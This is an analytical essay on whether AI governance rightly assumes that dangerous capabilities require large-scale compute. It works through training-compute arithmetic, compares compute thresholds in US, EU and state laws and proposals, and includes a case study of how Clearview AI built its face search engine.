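# Small actors, public data and dangerous AI capabilities: does AI governance rightly assume that capability needs scale?

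## What goes into a capability, and what it means to say it needs scale

AI governance consists of the laws, official guidance and company commitments that aim to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it focuses on the few companies able to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. This focus rests on the assumption that dangerous capabilities take so much computing power that only large organisations can have them, so a regulator who watches those organisations can see most of the danger.

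The resources behind AI systems vary enormously. Clearview AI sells face search, which uses a photograph of a person's face to find other pictures of them on the web. Its founder began in 2016 by recruiting a couple of engineers, according to Kashmir Hill's New York Times report, *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* (2020). One helped design a program to collect pictures of faces from across the web, and another refined a recognition algorithm from academic papers. Schneier (2020), in *Clearview AI and Facial Recognition*, quoted Hill's judgement that the system, whose database the company said held more than three billion images, went beyond anything the US government or Silicon Valley giants had built. The company had reportedly raised $17 million by 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Shadowy origin story has observers picking at Clearview AI*, which added that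 some people doubted the sum was so small.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, according to an estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and basic research. Most of the money was therefore spent on finding out how to build a frontier model, and the final training run costs much less. Budgets have since grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts spending on computing and infrastructure by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that also covers serving customers.

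### The four inputs

A capability is something a person can get an AI system to do, such as match a face or write a working computer program. It requires data, algorithms, computing power and skill.

Data is what a model learns from, or what a finished system searches. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on Llama 3, reports about 15 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one), against 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. Meta's engineers also removed duplicate pages, documents and lines, and trained smaller models to pick out the better text. A face search system can find only photographs that someone has collected, however much computing power it has.

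Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for training it. Many are public, which is how Clearview's engineer could start from academic papers. Meta, too, kept close to a standard published design and credited its gains mainly to better data and more computing. Elsewhere the algorithm seems to have made the difference. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, learned from more data than any model before it, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements the other companies had made, as the AI news site Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

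Governments have chosen to count computing power, but skill is also an input and is easier to overlook. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49% of the cost of developing frontier models to research staff, 47 to 67% to hardware and the small remainder to energy. Even where computing is most expensive, then, about a third of the money can go to skilled staff.

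One input can partly replace another. A better algorithm or cleaner data can achieve the same result with less computing. The claim that a capability needs scale therefore applies only to a particular date and state of knowledge, and only to some of the inputs. For example, the platforms from which Clearview took its pictures told Hill that their policies prohibited scraping, the automatic collection of material from public web pages. That obstacle was a rule about data, and a large computing budget would not have removed it.

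### Pre-training, fine-tuning and running a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them. Developers set the parameters in stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and a program adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. This stage gives the model its general knowledge and uses most of the computing. The resulting model still does not follow instructions reliably, so developers continue with post-training. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of chosen data to change what the model does. Anyone who has the parameters can fine-tune the model again. Running a model means giving it a question and computing the answer without changing the parameters.

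Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, stress the difference between this total, which is like the distance a car has driven, and a chip's speed in operations per second.

A rule of thumb gives the total for most language models:

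**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

*ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains where the 6 comes from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. To learn from that token, the computer must then work backwards through the model and calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Running a finished model needs only the first step, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

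The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's reported figure. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Fine-tuning that smaller model on 10 million tokens, roughly a hundred books, takes 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP. This is 1/200,000 of the compute used in the original training, because the number of parameters is the same and fine-tuning uses 1/200,000 as many tokens.

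Chip time and rental prices make these numbers easier to grasp. Heim and Koessler give the rated speed of an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, as 312 trillion operations per second. Training runs reach only part of a chip's rated speed. For a newer chip, the H800, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% of it and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Dividing the FLOP by the achieved speed gives the chip hours, and multiplying those by the rent gives the last column below.

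| Job | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one A100 at full rated speed | Chip rental on Denain and Wu's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 3,900 years | $46 million to $213 million |
| Pre-training, 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 | about 8.5 years | $100,000 to $470,000 |
| Fine-tuning, 7 billion parameters, 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^17 | about 22 minutes | $0.50 to $2.40 |

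These sums leave out wages, data and failed attempts. They also depend on assumptions about chips and prices. Heim and Koessler, who are more optimistic about both, estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which would make the top row about $27 million. No plausible correction would close the gap between the top and bottom rows.

The rule is accurate to within about 20% for ordinary models. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compared it with a fuller count of the operations in Llama 2 and found that the true total was 1.12 times the rule's figure for the 7-billion-parameter version and 1.20 times for the 70-billion one. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) puts the multiplier between 5 and 8 and uses 6 as its baseline. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. *UberWeb* (2026) lists one such model,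 Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active, so its training compute of 1.3 × 10^24 operations is about a thirtieth of what its full size would suggest.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores, also takes more computation per token. In the method that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes, the computer generates each answer, runs a reference copy of the model over it, and then trains the model on it. By the same arithmetic, these steps take 2, 2 and 6 operations per parameter for each token of the answer, or about ten in total.

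Large developers do far more post-training than the 10 million tokens in the example. Heim and Koessler estimate that, as of 2024, fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Post-training can therefore change a model's behavior a good deal with relatively little compute, but it can't supply the knowledge that comes from pre-training, which someone must already have paid for.

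### Three routes open to a small actor

A small actor is a person, or a group or company of up to a few dozen people, with no large computing cluster of its own. It can acquire a capability in three ways.

A small actor can build a system from public data, as Clearview did. The work is mostly collecting and indexing the data, and the model may be small and specialised.

A small actor can modify released weights, which are a model's learned parameters. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Meta released the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 this way, so anyone who downloads it gets the result of 3.8 × 10^25 training operations without paying for them. The starting model can also be much smaller. Puri (2026) notes in *Small models, big threats* that the original DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude pictures, was a variant of pix2pix, a lightweight image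 model.

A small actor can also rent a frontier model, paying the developer by the token without holding the weights. The price of using a model of a given quality has fallen quickly. Puri, of the research organisation RAND, reports that OpenAI charged $120 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in early 2023 and later offered a comparable model, GPT-4.1, at about a fifteenth of that price.

Each route can depend on something a large organisation made first. Clearview's pictures came partly from Facebook and YouTube, whose owners had spent years persuading people to post them. A modified model builds on pre-training that someone else did, and a rented one runs in its developer's data centre. The routes also overlap in practice, as in distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

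This dependence matters for policy because it determines who can still intervene. A company that rents out a model can watch how customers use it and close their accounts, as OpenAI has done with accounts that used its models for cyberattacks. A company that has published weights cannot recall them, so its last real chance to prevent misuse is before release. When a team has scraped public pages, the original hosts can object or sue, but the copies already exist. A small actor may succeed because the capability never needed scale, or because a large organisation paid for that scale earlier, and these two cases call for different rules.

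### Three claims about scale

The statement that dangerous capability needs scale bundles together three claims:

1. Reaching a capability first takes very large resources.
2. Having it later still does.
3. The dangerous capabilities are the ones that take such resources.

"Very large" here means out of a small actor's reach. Each claim has to be tested separately, because evidence against one may not count against the others. If only the claim about reaching a capability first is true, watching the largest developers gives the authorities early warning of what everyone will soon have, and some time to prepare. If the capability also stays out of small actors' reach later, the same monitoring can keep it in few hands. But if the dangerous capabilities are ones that small actors can reach, both claims can be true of frontier models while the harm comes from elsewhere.

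For general-purpose models, there is a strong case that reaching a capability first requires scale. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 13 times as much compute as the largest Llama 3 took and about 6,000 times as much as the 7-billion-parameter example. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

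Denain and Wu's accounts show why reaching a capability later might cost less than reaching it first. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower who learns this from publications, rumours or the leader's own model can avoid much of that spending. Such a follower should then spend a larger share of its research computing budget on final runs. Figures from two smaller Chinese companies give this uneven support. MiniMax spent 22.6% on final runs, well above OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai spent only 12.3%. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Both followers also spent well over $100 million on research computing in a year, so their experience is little guide to what a group of ten people could do.

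Even defenders of compute thresholds are cautious about using compute to measure danger. Heim and Koessler favour legal thresholds, which impose duties on developers who use more than a set amount of training compute, partly because typically only well-resourced organisations have that much. But compute is only indirectly related to risk. More compute goes with fewer prediction errors, fewer errors with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, and each of these correlations is imperfect. If each were 0.8, and each quantity affected only the next, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. The 0.8 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation between capability and risk. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and want to use it only as a first filter, with other laws to deal with risky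 small models.

Puri thinks that leaves too large a gap. He simulated the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud, sexual extortion and similar harms, and found that nearly all of them would run on consumer-grade hardware. He disagrees with Heim and Koessler less than it appears, because they are concerned with large-scale harm from general-purpose models, while he is concerned with harms that are already common. Much of the dispute is about which of these to call "dangerous".

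### What different kinds of evidence can settle

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a small team can do something, but it does not show how many others tried and failed, and journalists seldom write about the failures. Counts of released models and their downloads come closer to showing how common a practice is, though people may not use the models they download, and using them does not necessarily cause harm. Incident reports record harm or attempted harm. They are weaker evidence of what caused it because, as Puri observes, they rarely disclose which model an attacker used, and an attacker who used one might have managed without it.

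Experiments can deal with that last problem by comparing people who have an AI system with people who have only the tools they had before. But the setting is artificial, and volunteers doing a set task for a few hours may behave quite unlike a determined criminal. Measurements of cost and performance cover far more models, but they depend on how well the tests measure capability. Puri collected scores for over 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a fixed score had fallen about tenfold in a year, but he grants that developers may have tuned models to the tests. His simulation measured how much computing a campaign would need if a model under 30 billion parameters could do the job, but he concedes that nobody has fully proved that such a model can.

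Theoretical models derive conclusions from assumptions, such as that large developers gain more from each improvement than small ones do, and those conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions. Enforcement records show what happened after an authority found a small developer and decided to act, but they don't cover developers that no authority found.

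## What laws and proposals assume about scale

Governments began writing compute thresholds into law in October 2023 to decide which developers to watch. How much a rule assumes about scale depends on its purpose. Reporting duties are meant to give early warning, so they rely only on the first of the three claims about timing and cost, that large developers reach dangerous capabilities before anyone else. Licences, bans and export controls are meant to prevent people from getting a capability, which works only if getting it later also takes very large resources. Safety measures inside a company fall in between, because they protect the public from that company's model but not from imitations of it. Any rule that covers only large developers will miss dangers that don't require scale.

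### The first thresholds in Washington and Brussels

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set a reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations. A company planning to train a model above it had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model's weights, and report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. At the price Heim and Koessler assume, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in chip rental. When they wrote, in July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above the threshold. Because the order mostly demanded information, it relied on large developers reaching the dangerous capabilities first, but it would have been useful even if those capabilities became cheap soon afterwards.

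The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. That much computing costs $70,000 in chip time at the same price, or between $120,000 and $560,000 on Denain and Wu's less optimistic assumptions. A small company could afford any of these sums, so for biology the drafters did not assume that danger lay beyond a small actor's reach. Heim and Koessler are unsure that a compute threshold suits this field at all. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a great many developers could come under the rule, and data quality matters much more to what the tools can do. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

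The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which would cost about $7 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer may show that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its training data and number of users. Providers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as those on documentation and copyright.

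The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler infer that the law targets a moving group of models, and that the Commission would have to update the compute threshold as the frontier advances. On that reading, a capability could drop out of the strictest tier because newer models had overtaken it, even if it was still just as dangerous. That would be safe only if the capability had proved harmless or society had prepared for it in the meantime.

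Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies another party's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier cannot find out that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead. For the largest Llama 3 model, a third of the original compute is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $9 million of chip time. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, it is 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 67,000 times the compute needed to fine-tune that model on a hundred books' worth of text. Hardly any small actor who fine-tunes a downloaded model will exceed the cutoff. The rule spares many harmless modifiers the paperwork, and it is sensible if a modification that uses little compute cannot add much danger. No other European rule on general-purpose models depends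 so heavily on that assumption.

### California and New York

California's legislature passed its first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also treated a covered model as a new one once somebody had fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* recounts that he asked whether the law should go by the cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks. Its successor, SB 53, was much narrower, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and concentrated on developers who use "an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". SB 53 became law in September 2025 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

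SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two tiers of duties. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A frontier developer whose corporate group had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The revenue test measures who can afford to comply. It doesn't count investment, so a start-up could spend $70 million of its investors' money on a training run and still avoid the heavier duties.

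The law counts the computing power used in later fine-tuning toward its threshold. But it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so on a plain reading someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it for a few dollars doesn't qualify. The law also limits catastrophic risk to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving a frontier model. This excludes the use of a small model for fraud, stalking or fake nude pictures, however many people are harmed over time.

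California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They acknowledged that models from such companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state may then need another law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to change the law's definitions. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

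New York's RAISE Act once went further than California's law on distillation. An earlier New York State Senate text counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the Act before its 2026 amendment covered distilled models only if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its definition of a frontier model, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, doesn't mention distillation. The $5 million threshold had already exempted most small actors. Now a well-funded company can also use distillation to copy much of a frontier model's ability without being covered, as long as it uses less than 10^26 operations itself.

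The final Act uses California's 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from large frontier developers. The findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follow California's closely in places but omit the concession about smaller companies. Illinois has since also passed a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and all three states rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance around the world.

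### Chips and named companies

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. A revision in 2023 set the main threshold at a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold.

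In January 2025 the department added a control on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, exempting weights that a developer had already published. It dropped the whole rule that May. In January 2026 it also relaxed its chip policy, agreeing to consider case by case sales to China of chips up to roughly the level of NVIDIA's H200, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

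Export controls on chips depend on all three claims about scale, because they work only if a country without the chips can neither reach the capability first nor catch up later with little compute. They may well slow down the states and large companies they target, but they can do very little about a person who needs one A100 GPU for 22 minutes.

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 sets no numerical threshold. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies signed it, and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution"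 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the Accord's terms as "police yourselves". The Accord is voluntary and not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

A list of named companies reflects the assumption that dangerous capabilities need scale as clearly as any threshold does. It implies that a handful of American companies can contain the danger by managing themselves well. It leaves out the Chinese developers of open-weight models and provides no way to identify a small company that was overlooked.

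### Licences and a treaty

Proposals go further than the laws. Four US senators, Romney, Reed, Moran and King, suggested a framework under which developers above a compute threshold would have to give notice, evaluate their models and obtain a licence before deployment. A model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have required registration and standard tests for models trained on less compute, and a permit before training or deployment for those trained on more. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, describes both proposals. Refusing a licence is useful only if nobody can build a model with the same capabilities using less compute than the threshold, so licensing depends much more than reporting does on capabilities continuing to require large amounts of compute.

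The strictest proposal is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and co-authors (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which aims to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them would take two years to reach 10^24 at full speed, and five or six years at a more realistic 35% of full speed. The registration limit is therefore low enough to stop anyone from quickly carrying out a banned run on unregistered clusters.

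A small company could afford to reach these limits. At Heim and Koessler's price, 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, evidently in the expectation that capabilities will come to need less compute. Other proposals assume that scale will remain necessary, whereas this one would try to keep it necessary. Even so, a specialised model or a face search engine could fall well under both limits.

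### Rules that ignore scale

Some laws regulate what people do, regardless of model size. The EU AI Act bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The ban applies equally to a multinational and to two people with a rented server. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to obtain consent before collecting someone's face geometry. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. These laws depend on an authority or a victim being able to find the developer and enforce a judgment, which is often difficult when the developer is small and abroad.

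The table compares the texts. "Partly" means that a rule would lose some of its value, but not all, if the claim were false.

| Text | Who or what it covers | Must reaching the capability first take scale? | Must having it later take scale? | Must the danger lie in capabilities that take scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Yes | No | Yes |
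| The same order, biology | Models above 10^23 operations, trained mainly on biological sequences | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk (2024) | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| European Commission guidelines (2025) | Modifiers who use more than a third of the original compute | No | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes | Partly | Yes |
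| New York RAISE Act (amended March 2026, in force January 2027) | As in California | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| US chip export controls (2022, relaxed in part January 2026) | Sellers of chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White House Accord (September 2026, voluntary) | Six named companies | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Licensing proposals in the US | Developers above a compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
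| Draft treaty by Scher and co-authors (2025) | Training above 10^24 FLOP is banned; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must register | Yes | Yes, with limits on research to keep it so | Yes |
| EU ban on untargeted face scraping (2024) | Anyone who sells or uses such a system | No | No | No |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | Private companies that collect biometric data | No | No | No |
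| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Anyone who publishes intimate images without consent, and the platforms that host them | No | No | No |

### Why regulators count compute

Developers can calculate a model's training compute from its design and the amount of data before training begins. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that they already do this, because a training run costing millions needs planning. Outsiders can check the figure afterwards. Cloud companies already bill by the chip hour, and Heim and Koessler point out that a provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Evading a threshold is also hard, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it will usually get a weaker model.

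Tests of what a model can do come closer to measuring danger. But evaluators have no agreed standard for them, thorough ones are slow and expensive, and a developer can run them only once the model exists. By then it may have abilities that nobody expected. During the development of GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and the scores began to jump at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to marking that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. For many purposes, though, only a correct answer is useful, so these jumps could still surprise a regulator.

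A compute threshold also spares small developers, because training runs that use more compute cost more. Heim and Koessler consider this a main advantage. A much lower threshold would lose it, as the Institute for Law and AI's article counts over 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, up from two in 2017. Both works therefore prefer a high threshold. This is also one reason legislators cannot simply lower the threshold whenever a capability takes less compute to reach.

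### The objection, and the reply that a threshold is only a filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarized her argument for policymakers. Cohere develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

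Cohere argues that compute is a poor guide to capability, because better data, better algorithms and improvements after pre-training can all raise performance without more pre-training. It also argues that capability is a poor guide to risk, which also depends on what data a model learned from, who uses it and for what, and how much work went into making it safe. Cohere says thresholds work well in other fields, where the link between the measure and the harm is direct and well documented, as it is for low birth weight in infants. Without such a link, a threshold may draw attention to large harmless models and away from harms that are already happening, and it may tempt developers to game the compute count.

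Cohere's examples are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem. One is that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion. This compares parameter counts, whereas the thresholds count training compute. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so at the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, they took about 7 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The better model had about a 22nd of the parameters but a fifth of the compute. That gap still counts against treating compute as a measure of capability, but it is small compared with the range the thresholds are meant to sort. Cohere also objected that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, which no longer holds because Grok 4 took about five times the compute of the highest one.

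A third example is more relevant to cost. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images, and a year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips. Much of that gain came from more suitable hardware, so the example is weak evidence about counting operations, but it is good evidence that the cost of a capability can fall sharply soon after it is first achieved.

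Defenders reply that they want a threshold only as a first filter, not as a measure of risk. Heim and Koessler propose that models above the threshold go on to proper testing, with the results deciding what the developer must do. If a large model proves harmless, the developer can drop the precautions. Heim and Koessler compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration before studying the danger to wildlife in detail. Transformer makes the same case and adds that without some filter, regulators would have to demand costly tests of every new model, which would ruin start-ups and mostly examine models that could not be dangerous.

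The reply works well for large, harmless models, whose developers lose only the cost of testing. It is much weaker for small, dangerous ones, because a model below the threshold is never tested, so the second stage can't correct the mistake, however good the tests are. Whether this matters depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold, which we can't learn from a better account of what thresholds are for.

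Defenders of compute thresholds accept that they don't cover every risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that "Not all risks come from large models." Its example is MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours when researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. Transformer calls thresholds "poorly suited" to the spread of non-consensual sexual imagery. Heim and Koessler write that "most requirements should not hinge on the amount of training compute". They would deal with the remaining risks through rules on particular uses, copyright and privacy duties on all general-purpose models whatever their compute, and tort and criminal law.

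The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hooker's critics limit their claim that dangerous capabilities need scale to one class, severe harms that no model can yet cause but a more capable general-purpose one might. They expect these capabilities to appear first in the largest models. Transformer's essay explicitly covers only that first appearance, not what to do when smaller models gain the same abilities. The Institute for Law and AI's article expresses the hope that the delay before then will give people time to build defences.

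European data protection law, one of the precedents Heim and Koessler cite, suggests a different kind of filter. It requires an impact assessment from organisations that process personal data "on a large scale", which most member states define by the number of people concerned. A similar test would cover a face search engine with billions of photographs, which a compute threshold would miss. The Institute for Law and AI's article suggests that a lower threshold may be justified for models with released weights, since other people can train them further and the developer cannot take them back. None of the compute thresholds in the table distinguishes between models with released and unreleased weights.

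## Case reports: face search engines built by small teams

Clearview AI is the best-documented case of a small team using public data to build something that much larger companies had decided not to sell. Kashmir Hill, who exposed the company in January 2020, at first assumed that a technical mastermind was behind it. In The Markup's *Face Scanning and the Freedom to "Be Stupid In Public"* (2023), she recalled that she never quite found one, and that the technology had become accessible enough for "marginal characters" to make a very powerful tool. If she is right, Clearview is strong evidence against the second claim about scale, that having a capability later still takes very large resources.

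### How Clearview was built

Clearview's technical founder, Hoan Ton-That, had previously built consumer apps. As Hill told Hendrix (2023), in *Your Face Belongs to Us*, Ton-That dropped out of college in Australia at 19 and moved to Silicon Valley in 2007. There he made Facebook quizzes, then iPhone games, and later an app that put Donald Trump's hair on any face in a photo. In 2016 he met Richard Schwartz, a former adviser to New York mayor Rudy Giuliani, and the two decided to start a face recognition company. Charles Johnson, a far-right provocateur, says that he introduced them and was also a co-founder. According to Biometric Update, Ton-That concedes only that Johnson helped connect people with the company in its early days.

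The founders registered Smartcheckr in New York in February 2017 and Clearview AI in Delaware that August, according to incorporation records found by BuzzFeed News. Ton-That said that he developed the scraping tools while Schwartz covered the running costs. An early funding round raised $1.4 million from investors including the billionaire Peter Thiel. At Heim and Koessler's price, a training run at California's threshold would cost fifty times that amount. *Steal Your Face* cites a figure of $7 million in total funding from the funding tracker PitchBook, and by March 2021 the company was reportedly valued at $109 million.

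Most of what Clearview needed to build its face search engine was free. Researchers had shared face recognition algorithms online, and few websites protected their pictures well against mass downloading, as Hill explained in Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*. Clearview scraped millions of sites, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Venmo and YouTube. But the work involved more people than the couple of engineers in Hill's first report. In *Book Review*, an account of Hill's book on the company, Kolbe-Guyot notes that Ton-That, his collaborators and numerous subcontractors spent years collecting photographs.

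Some version of the tool may have worked as early as January 2017. In a sales pitch to the Hungarian government, the company said it had used its technology to keep anti-fascists out of a party in Washington around Trump's inauguration that month. A sales pitch is poor evidence that the technology worked well. When BuzzFeed News asked about another early pitch, to a white nationalist running for Congress, Ton-That replied that the technology it described "did not even exist".

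The founders had no particular customer in mind. They approached hotels, property companies and billionaires, and settled on the police only after a security executive who had worked for the New York department suggested his old colleagues. The grocery magnate John Catsimatidis, who tried the app, had a waiter photograph his daughter and her date in a restaurant to identify the man. Police forces paid little for it. Atlanta's police bought three one-year licences for $6,000, while rival bids included one of $42,000 and another of $75,000 a year.

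Officials had a chance to notice the company before the press did. About six months before Hill's first article, Clearview demonstrated the app to a group of Democratic state attorneys general in a private box at a Rolling Stones concert. Hill told The Markup that some called it creepy, but none opened an investigation after seeing it. She thinks people who see a new technology often assume it already existed.

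The company then grew quickly. Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images* reported 3,100 law enforcement clients in March 2022, although a year later Gizmodo's *Cops Used Creepy Clearview AI a Million Times, CEO Says* reported at least 2,400 agencies. Police had run two million searches by June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. By February 2026 Clearview had a $9.2 million contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement and a new agreement with Customs and Border Protection, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026). Clearview was small when it built the capability, but government customers supported its later growth.

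### How a face search works

A program first finds the face in a photograph and crops the picture around it. A neural network then turns the crop into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding vector. The individual numbers do not represent anything as simple as the width of a nose. Training uses many photographs of the same people and adjusts the network until it produces similar lists for pictures of one person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The trained network can then do the same for people who were not in the training data.

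The search engine stores one list for every face it has collected, together with the address of the page where the picture appeared. When a user uploads a photograph, the engine computes the list for that face and looks for the stored lists closest to it. A common measure of closeness between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

**similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)**

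Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. The engine returns the pages containing the highest-scoring faces. It doesn't need anyone's name in advance, because the page it finds often includes one.

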